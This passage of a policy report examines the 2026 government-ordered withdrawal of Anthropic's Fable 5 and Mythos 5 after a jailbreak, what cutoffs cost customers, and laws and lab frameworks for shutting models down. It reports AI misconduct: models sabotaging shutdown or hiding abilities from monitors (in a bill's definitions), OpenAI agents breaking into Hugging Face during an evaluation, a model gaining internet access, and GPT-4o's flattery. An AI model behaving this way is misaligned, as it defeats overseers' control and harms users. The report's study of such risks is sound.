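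It is harder to establish when Google and Microsoft withdrew Fable 5. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record the model's launch on 9 June but neither its withdrawal nor its return, and Microsoft seems to have published no time either. Both companies had stopped serving it at some point, because when the dispute ended Anthropic said it still had to re-enable the model on all three clouds. On 29 June, while Fable 5 was still withdrawn, Microsoft made the other Claude models generally available in Microsoft Foundry, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

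### The staged return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think no developer can currently build. The government eventually settled for much less. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases, and promised closer cooperation, including earlier government access to new models and work on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

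Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, when the government approved it for a selected group of users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that they operate or defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 was the less protected model, but officials could approve its users by name, which was impossible for Fable 5. Defenders of revocable access recommend this kind of approved list, although here the government introduced it two weeks into the shutdown. Neither side had one ready for such an order on 12 June, even though Anthropic already knew who its Mythos customers were.

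The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. The technical work was again quick. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a successful request at 2:50 am Eastern time on 1 July.

But the return was patchy at first. The tester found that Fable 5 was listed as active in five AWS regions, up from two on 10 June, but only the route through American data centres worked. The global route, which AWS had used in its instructions for the model, returned server errors. A third route, designed to work like Anthropic's API, could not find the model in any region. The tester had not tried that route before the shutdown, so it may never have worked.

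| Channel | Stopped | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | 9:59 pm on 12 June, for one account | 1 July |
| AWS | Between about 9:26 and 10:25 pm on 12 June | By 2:50 am on 1 July, on one route |
| GitHub Copilot | 12 June | 1 July |
| Google Cloud | No published time | Soon after 1 July |
| Microsoft Foundry | No published time | Soon after 1 July |

GitHub announced Fable 5's return to Copilot. Around the time the controls were lifted, Google Cloud had told developers that the model would be "returning soon".

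Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic said would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. A programmer who chose Fable 5 for difficult debugging may therefore still be without it for some of that work, which the weaker model handles instead.

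### Whether the danger justified the order

The government based its case less on what Amazon's researchers had extracted from Fable 5 than on what they might have extracted next. The presidential adviser David Sacks made this point when he described Fable 5 as Mythos with guardrails. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. If researchers could get past the safeguards within two days, others might get further. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof". Another official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a national security threat, because none exceeded the level set by Mythos.

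Officials also objected to how Anthropic reacted. Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of Politico's reporting, senior officials called the export controls a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation, and said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Amodei directly that he was making a bad decision. One source told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

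Suspected Chinese access may have been another reason. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a group linked to China had got into Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this during the talks about the jailbreak. Trust had already suffered when the company added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked the company to cut off a telecoms firm some weeks before the June order, and that it had quickly done so. Their article also cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

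Anthropic's main reply was to give several other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

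Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an interest in the result, but the comparison has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. The security executives who signed the open letter against the order took a similar view. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

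The comparison is good evidence about the particular technique. If a free model that nobody can withdraw will do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 prevents almost none of the harm. The comparison is weaker evidence about the government's larger fear, because it does not show what a better jailbreak would have let Fable 5 do. The thousands of hours of testing matter more on that question. They make a universal jailbreak less likely but do not rule one out, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one.

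The terms of the settlement don't fit the larger fear very well, though. The new classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported, and its wider margin may stop some others, but the same powerful model is still behind it. If the danger was that someone would find another way in, most of it remained on 1 July. The order was also an awkward remedy for a jailbreak, since as written it would have left American criminals free to use one. It fits a worry about Chinese access much better, but that worry concerned Mythos and gave little reason to withdraw Fable 5 from the public.

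The government's best argument may be that a pause would have caused little disruption. Hardly anyone could have come to depend on a model that was three days old, so even a small chance of serious danger might have justified taking it offline for a day or two while experts checked the report. Eighteen days of controls are much harder to defend on the public evidence. The National Security Agency's assessment, which the government has not published, could change that judgement.

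### Where the test was easy

Because the models were new, they were easy to withdraw and losing them did little harm. Many customers were still waiting for access or had not switched Fable 5 on. GitHub was introducing it gradually and had left it off by default for business customers. To turn it on, their administrators had to accept that Anthropic would keep their prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days. AWS was still extending access to more accounts.

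Because the older Claude models stayed available, customers could keep working by changing a model name. Notion, which makes a note-taking and office app, did this by switching to a fallback model. If the fault had been in something all Claude models shared, Anthropic might have had to withdraw the older ones too, and its customers would have had to move to another provider.

Everyone who had to act also cooperated. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it within hours, and AWS did what Anthropic asked. The case is therefore little evidence of what would happen if a provider went to court first, or if a cloud company hesitated because its own customers would suffer. It also didn't involve stolen weights or a model that was working against the shutdown.

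Anthropic withdrew the models from customers, but at least one of them, Fable 5, was almost certainly still running. The order barred foreign employees, but not American ones, from using the models, and the company spent the following weeks building a new classifier for Fable 5, which government researchers tested. Withdrawing a model only from customers is reasonable when the danger comes from users. If the danger came from the model itself, the company would also have to stop its internal copies, and customers whose requests had begun to fail would have no way of knowing whether it had.

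## What a cutoff costs dependent customers

A dependent customer is one whose product or work fails or gets worse without access to a model. At first, its requests fail. After it switches to a fallback model, some answers may be worse, and engineers have to adapt and retest every task that used the old model. The replacement may also cost more. A customer that built a product on the model can lose some of its own users, who may not come back when access is restored.

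Under the standard contracts, the customer bears nearly all the losses from a cutoff. The size of those losses depends mostly on how soon the customer can get an adequate fallback working.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company uses a hosted model for 10,000 tasks a day. The model succeeds at 90 percent of them, and staff redo each failure by hand at a cost of $5. The provider then withdraws the model for 18 days, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable. The company has 180,000 tasks to complete in that time.

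If a fallback is ready and succeeds on 80 percent of tasks, the company has 18,000 more failures than usual, which cost $90,000 to redo. Without a fallback, staff must do all 162,000 tasks that the model would have completed, which costs $810,000. The daily cost is $5,000 with a fallback and $45,000 without one, so each day spent getting a fallback to work costs an extra $40,000.

| Time needed to get the fallback working | Days with no model | Days on the fallback | Extra cost |
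|---|---|---|---|
| None, because it is ready | 0 | 18 | $90,000 |
| Two days | 2 | 16 | $170,000 |
| Ten days | 10 | 8 | $490,000 |
| No fallback at all | 18 | 0 | $810,000 |

The last figure assumes the company can find the staff. If each task takes ten minutes, the 9,000 tasks a day that the model used to complete would need 1,500 hours of work, or nearly 190 people on eight-hour shifts. With a fallback, the 1,000 extra failures a day would need about 21 people. A company might find 21 people by moving staff between teams, but it probably couldn't find 190 in a week, so a lot of the work would be delayed or never get done.

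The example also leaves out failures that staff miss. Suppose 1 percent of the fallback's answers are wrong but look right, and each costs $100 later. Those 1,800 mistakes would cost $180,000, twice the cost of redoing the work that staff caught.

Lost users could matter more to an integrator than either. If it has 50,000 subscribers paying $20 a month and 2 percent of them leave, it loses $20,000 a month in revenue, and the loss continues after it regains access to the model.

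### How integrators coped

The June withdrawal caused Notion little visible trouble. Notion announced that it had disabled Fable 5 at 11:04 pm Eastern time on 12 June, about an hour after Simon Willison's first failed request. Users could no longer choose the model for their personal agent, and Custom Agents set to Fable 5 would run on Opus 4.8 instead. According to Notion's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026), the company rated the incident minor, and it lasted 18 days and 19 hours.

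That rating describes Notion's service as a whole, so it is of little use in judging the effect on a user whose agent did noticeably worse on Opus 4.8. Notion gave no figures on the agents' results in its notices. But this was about as easy as a switch can be, since both models came from Anthropic and one was only days old.

Anthropic's own coding tool also switched some users to another model automatically. *Fable 5 Went Dark, and the Runbook Was Missing* describes a Claude Code session that displayed a banner mid-task and continued on Opus 4.8. The banner at least alerted the programmer to check the rest of the work more carefully.

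Customers that return to the original model may also have to test it again. Because Fable 5 had a new classifier, a customer that had tested the model in June could not assume it would behave the same way in July.

In June 2025, Windsurf lost most of its direct Claude capacity but still had paying users who wanted the models, so it rationed what was left. According to Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access*, free users and those trialing the paid plan lost direct access to the affected Claude models and could regain it only by adding their own API key. Paying users kept access but could expect slower responses and occasional gaps.

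Windsurf also tried to move users to other models. It cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from one credit to 0.75 credits per request, discounted OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and still offered its own model, SWE-1, for free. The discounts made switching less expensive for users, but Windsurf presumably earned less on each request. Neowin expected the loss of Claude on the free plan to make developers less likely to choose Windsurf. That is plausible, since integrators hope free users will pay later, but it is unknown how many users left.

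Cursor's users would have been able to keep OpenAI's models by supplying their own keys, but only for part of the product. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, lists the functions that a user's own OpenAI key does not cover:

- Cursor Tab, which suggests code as the programmer types
- Auto, which chooses a model for each request
- cloud and background agents, and automations
- the command-line tool, and the interfaces that let other software use Cursor.

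These functions depend on model access that Cursor itself arranges. A programmer who mostly typed questions to a GPT model in the editor could have continued with a personal key, billed separately by OpenAI. A team that used an automation to check its code every night with an OpenAI model would have had to choose and test another model. The cutoff never took effect, so nobody found out how well the partial replacement worked.

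A fallback can't make up for the time some customers lose. Camille Stewart Gloster told Bloomberg Government that many companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find security flaws before attackers had similar tools. She thought the time for this was already running out and that the June order shortened it further. Leaving a flaw unpatched for three more weeks would do most companies no harm, but it could do enormous harm to the few whose flaws are exploited in that time.

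### Failures that raise no error

Switching to another company's model is harder than switching between two Claude models. On the Saturday after the June withdrawal, a developer named Kondratiuk tried switching the AI workflow he relied on most, which turns a written specification into a list of engineering tasks. In *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night*, he says he had assumed for months that he could move to a second supplier but had never tested this.

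His short prompt left out a lot of structure because the original model had always filled it in correctly. When the second model gave vague, unstructured answers to the same prompt, he spent twenty minutes spelling out the output format and rules such as the maximum size of a task.

The other fault was more dangerous. One step relied on a tool call, which the model uses to get current data from an outside program. The second model used a different format for tool calls, so the call did nothing. The workflow continued with old data and produced a plausible answer without an error message. Kondratiuk says he caught the mistake only because he was looking for problems.

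This is one developer's account of one workflow, and a moderator of the site where he published it commented that he seemed to have used an AI tool to help write it. But the fault he describes is believable, because a program that checks only whether it received an answer cannot detect that the answer is based on last week's data.

Other developers who commented on the article disagreed about how hard switching has to be. Aliaksei Zelianouski runs a game that uses more than 20 models from eight providers, and he found it surprisingly easy to make them interchangeable. The only real complication he mentioned was that Anthropic and Google encrypt their models' reasoning, so a model that takes over mid-conversation can't read the previous model's reasoning. He had never seen this make a visible difference. His experience is fairly consistent with Kondratiuk's, because Zelianouski had designed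 his software for switching from the start.

### How the Defense Department replaced Claude

The best evidence about replacing a deeply integrated model comes from a customer that decided to leave. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the US military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk and ordering his department to stop using its products. Anthropic did not revoke access, and Claude kept running while the department looked for replacements. The case shows how much work a replacement takes, but the department had far more time than a sudden cutoff would have allowed.

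Claude had quickly become important to the Pentagon. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to get its model approved for the Pentagon's classified networks, and Claude was still the only model deployed there when commanders were ordered to remove it. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the military used Claude mainly to sift intelligence reports, including during the war with Iran, and that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare.

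#### The deadline

Hegseth announced the ban on 27 February and allowed six months, which would have ended on 27 August. On 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days, moving the deadline to 2 September. On 2 April she restarted the 180 days with a nearly identical memo, making the final deadline 29 September. Users could apply for an exemption only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), and had to show that mission-critical work had no viable alternative.

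Much of this time passed before the people who had to do the work were formally notified. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. The Air Force Research Laboratory formally notified its contractors on 9 July and told them to remove every Anthropic product by 1 September. A contractor that first learned of the deadline from that letter had less than eight weeks of the seven-month phase-out to comply.

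Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude, which was not always obvious because a program bought from one firm may send requests to Anthropic through another. The research laboratory wanted an inventory of these uses by 1 August, before the removal.

#### What replacement involved

Replacing Claude with another model was easier for Palantir than rebuilding the software that used it. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on the military's secure networks, said it was "simple to swap out the models". But Palantir's Maven Smart Systems, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and for choosing targets, contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software, according to a source quoted by Air Force Times (2026).

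The department also had to approve the replacements for classified use. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. One official said some staff had meanwhile gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Developers expected to lose the agents they had built to sift data.

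A replacement model also makes different mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people come to trust machines too much, told Scientific American that users who had learned to spot Claude's errors might keep looking for those and miss the new model's. She expected people with the most customised workflows to be the most at risk, and they had presumably also benefited the most from Claude.

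Some staff resisted the change. Air Force Times describes users who delayed it because they were still building workflows with Claude, and a federal agency's chief information officer who planned to go slowly in the hope of a settlement. Contractors had to choose between committing to another provider and leaving Claude in a way that would make it easy to return. These delays made sense for each office, but if the talks failed, the offices would have less time to do the same work.

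#### Where it stands

On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest should follow by the end of the month. He said the Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). His forecast doesn't confirm that the department finished on time.

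If the 90 percent figure is roughly right, the department moved much faster than Saunders expected. It may have shortened its approval process, or found that a new model inside an approved system needs less checking than a new system. Michael led the dispute with Anthropic, so he has good reason to present the move as a success. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. In March an IT contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both may be right, since the models changed a good deal between March and September.

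The order still stands. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In August, a court in California had set aside a separate designation made under a different law. Appeals in both cases could take years. If Anthropic won, some contractors might have to reverse some of the changes they had just made.

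#### What a sudden cutoff would have done

In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving operations in Iran from Claude to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). If access to Claude had ended on the day of the order, those wartime operations would have had no approved model for at least that long.

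Michael had worried about a cutoff since January, when Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in its raid on Venezuela. "What if this software went down", he recalled thinking, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic described its question as routine and later told the court that it had no remote "kill switch". But the department did depend on a single supplier, which Michael later called a mistake regardless of the company. The department now wants several models on its networks.

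### What studies of lost access have measured

Researchers have had few chances to measure what people lose when a model becomes unavailable. The best-known chance came in Italy at the end of March 2023, when the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examines how Italy's ban affected programmers. It uses data on the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. It compares the change in Italy after the ban with the change elsewhere over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. Italian developers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered. Searches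 for ways around internet blocks rose in Italy, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

That 50 percent figure is a poor guide to the effect of a ban, because the two economists replaced the paper with a larger one that reached a different result. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used daily data on the quantity and quality of code from more than 36,000 GitHub users. After the ban, less experienced Italian developers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of developers who suddenly lost a language model, summarises the overall effect on quantity and quality as statistically insignificant, although Italian users did close fewer issues (the bug reports and tasks that developers track on GitHub).

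ChatGPT may have been hurting beginners in early 2023, perhaps because they accepted bad code from it. Even if so, we can infer little from this about customers who depend on API access. Most people used ChatGPT by copying text in and out of a web page, so losing it broke no product, and a blocked user could often reach it through another country. A company whose software calls a withdrawn model has no similar workaround.

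Sudden losses of access help researchers study what a language model contributes. *Beyond Code* points out that people who choose to adopt a model may already be more skilled or motivated than those who don't, which makes the model's own effect hard to isolate. A ban takes the model away from everyone at once, whatever their skill or motivation. But the harm from losing a model isn't simply equal to the benefit of adopting it, because someone who has used one for two years may have forgotten how to work without it, or never learned.

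A more recent study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), used diaries to examine what office workers experienced without a language model. Diaries can reveal habits that a count of code changes would miss, but they can't measure how much money a company loses when its API requests fail.

The June 2026 withdrawal could provide better numbers. Only some of GitHub's business customers had switched on Fable 5 in Copilot, so researchers could compare how much code each group finished, and how many errors it contained, before and after 12 June. The companies that switched it on first were probably unusually keen on AI, and researchers would have to account for that. The effect would probably be small because customers had used the model so little.

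### What lowers the cost

The easiest way to prepare for a cutoff is to list which tasks use which model. Kondratiuk fitted his list on a single page, noting beside each workflow whether it had to keep running and when he had last tested a fallback. A large organisation needs the same information from its suppliers, as the Pentagon's contractors discovered. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Claude everywhere instead of examining every use by every contractor, partly because that would have been slow and expensive.

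The next step is to run important tasks on the second model before an emergency. In a later comment, Kondratiuk said a rehearsal on a less important workflow had revealed two silent failures within ten minutes. He now requires every fallback to keep a log showing whether each step happened. Testers should also compare the second model's answers with known correct ones, because a plausible answer based on old data would pass any test that only checks for a response.

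The best choice of second model depends on the kind of cutoff the customer fears. Another model from the same provider is the easiest to switch to, as Notion's experience suggests, but it does not help if the provider closes the whole account or finds a fault in all its models. A model from another company covers both cases but requires more testing. Popular AI recommends keeping instructions, tests and prompts in ordinary files alongside the code, because they are much easier to move than memories and automations stored in one company's product.

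Whether a tested fallback is worth its cost depends on how long it would take to improvise one. Suppose the company in the worked example would spend $30,000 a year to keep a fallback ready. If it could improvise one in two days, having one ready would save $80,000 per cutoff, so the spending is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of an 18-day cutoff is above 37.5 percent. If improvising would take ten days, having one ready would save $400,000, and the chance would only have to be above 7.5 percent. A small firm with one simple workflow can therefore reasonably wait until a cutoff happens, but a bank or a military command can't, because its approvals alone may take months.

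Notice helps in the same way, because the customer can do some of the work of switching while the old model still runs. If the company needs ten days to switch, five days' notice saves it $200,000. By that measure, Cursor's notice was worth far more than Windsurf's. But notice only helps if the customer uses it, and the Air Force produced one page in seven weeks of its notice.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any digital service they buy that supports a critical or important function. The firm must identify alternatives, plan how to move the work and its data to another supplier or back in-house, and test and review the plan. The contract must also provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm moves.

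The Act's definition of a digital service is broad enough that it probably covers some hosted models, such as one that screens payments for fraud, even though the Act wasn't written with language models in mind. A bank that uses a model only to draft internal newsletters would not need an exit plan for it.

A guaranteed transition period would not have helped on 12 June, because the export order overrode Anthropic's contracts. In a case like that, a European bank would have to rely on its own tested plan, with an alternative that the order did not cover.

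## Who can order a cutoff, and whether they would

The provider, the US government and the European Commission each have some power to cut off all of a hosted model's users in a market. The provider needs nobody's permission, and a few executives can make the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject its advice under the oversight of a board committee. The US government and the Commission must first find a legal basis.

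### The US government

The order that stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 probably rested on the Export Administration Regulations, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). These rules let the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

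Export controls are hard to apply to a hosted model because it's unclear what the provider exports. The weights never leave its servers, so controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not its customers. The model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone carry out a cyberattack. But that argument applies only to dangerous answers, and to justify blocking all foreign use, the government would need to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop them. Remote use of American software has not traditionally counted as an export, though Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to change this.

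An essay in the Harvard Law Review also calls the regulations a strained fit. The Commerce Department has said that potential access to controlled information is not a release of it, and a model's answers don't exist until someone asks for them. The department could in theory have put the model on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

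Anthropic obeyed the order, and the government lifted it before any court ruled on these questions. The government may have more power in practice than in law, since a company threatened with criminal penalties will usually comply with an order before challenging it.

That threat may also affect companies that never receive a letter. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing advanced models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute. But later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a broad release. Adam Conner describes these events as licensing in all but name in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American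 Progress). Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that in October the framework was still unpublished and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

OpenAI's customers lost no access they already had, so this was a delayed release, not a revocation. Still, it suggests that the government can get what it wants without issuing an order. Conner's think tank politically opposes the administration, but he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need power to restrict a model temporarily. He wants Congress to attach conditions to that power, including mandatory disclosure and court review.

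### Bills that would require an off switch

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build the means for a "full shutdown" and describe the conditions under which it would use them. It would also have had to take into account the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, not by how risky their uses were. The law California adopted a year later requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to be able to shut their models down.

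A federal bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has since revived the idea. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July. It would require the largest providers to be able to stop a model, cut off users' access to it, or suspend particular accounts, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Rep. Lieu's office quoted a supporter as saying that no existing law guarantees that developers can shut down a system that escapes human control.

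The bill defines a covered incident as one of the following:

- a model sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction
- a model hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The definition excludes whatever happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The June jailbreak probably would not have qualified, because Amazon's researchers found it while testing the model. The exclusion might also apply to OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026, in which agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Lawyers could argue that the agents had left the test by then, but the bill would be clearer if its definition included real damage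 caused during a test.

A provider would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The provider could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, a serious penalty for most companies but a small one for a provider earning billions of dollars a month.

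Like SB 1047, the bill addresses disruption. It would direct the Secretary to consider requiring graduated measures, such as moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, and to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure. These provisions concern what providers must be able to do, so they would not guarantee that a hospital has a working backup on the day of an order.

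### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act already gives the Commission a similar power over general-purpose models. Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate" (July 2026 version, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*). Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

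The Commission can also ask for milder measures. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a risk across the EU, it can ask the provider to reduce that risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92* says that independent experts may carry out such an evaluation and get access to the model through its API or to its source code. Before requesting any measure, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider then offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

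This procedure suits a risk that develops over weeks. Article 93 doesn't require the dialogue, so the Commission could skip it in an emergency, but it would still need evidence and a cooperative provider. The Commission's power is also limited to the EU market. A model withdrawn only there would keep running on American servers, and European users could try to reach it by the same indirect routes that Chinese users have taken. If the model were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developer did not intend, an EU withdrawal would protect European customers from harm caused by their own use of it, but not from what it does for customers elsewhere.

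### What the laboratories promise

Companies' safety frameworks cover when to release a model in much more detail than when to withdraw it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, lists the features these frameworks share, including a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the company has adequate protections. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Neither commitment covers what happens if the protections fail once the model is widely used.

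OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* does cover models already in use. It includes a plan for safety incidents, which monitoring software, employees or users can report. Staff then investigate the cause and "take containment actions", according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Containment could mean withdrawing the model, but it could also mean closing an account or adding a filter.

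After the June order, Anthropic proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, with four criteria, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It helps with a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
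| Ease of weaponization | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It requires specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on capability gain, because weaker models found the same flaws. Its scores on the last two criteria are less obvious, because asking a model to fix some code sounds easy to repeat, but Amazon reported the technique privately. The proposal doesn't say how to combine the scores, and a single total could hide that an easy, well-known trick gives attackers almost nothing.

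The scale would have given Anthropic and the government a common vocabulary in June, but no rule for deciding when to withdraw a model. Even for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promised only to begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it had confirmed the severity. The criteria also don't account for the harm a cutoff would cause. And because they cover only jailbreaks by users, they are of little help if the model itself is the problem.

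### GPT-4o comes back

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 gives some idea of how a provider reacts when people object to losing a model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some described losing a friend. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman said that paying users would get GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it.

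OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for product reasons rather than safety reasons, so it had little reason to resist the protest that followed. Businesses that used the model through the API had never lost it. The protest came mostly from individuals who liked the model, yet it succeeded almost immediately. Customers who depended on a model for payroll or medical records would have stronger arguments against a cutoff and more legal resources.

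In an earlier case, pressure worked in the opposite direction. In April 2025, an update caused GPT-4o to flatter users excessively, and OpenAI began to undo it after three days. Users were complaining about the update, so undoing it was both safe and popular. Neither case shows what OpenAI would do if users loved a dangerous model.

The months after GPT-4o's return come closer to that situation. In late August, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI kept the model but soon began sending some emotionally sensitive messages to another model, which annoyed some of GPT-4o's admirers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with two weeks' notice, when by its own count only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. OpenAI apparently found a partial measure acceptable while many people cared about GPT-4o, and withdrew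 the model fully when few did. That fits the sceptics' prediction, although the lawsuit's allegations remain disputed and OpenAI may have thought the partial measure was enough.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has been much more willing to stop its own work. In July 2026 it described unwanted behaviour in an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. Staff paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the behaviour, strengthened the safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring.

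The Hugging Face break-in that month led to a larger pause. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

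OpenAI reported that these measures came at great cost and delayed its research, and it estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. Anthropic had argued days earlier that its own safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*).

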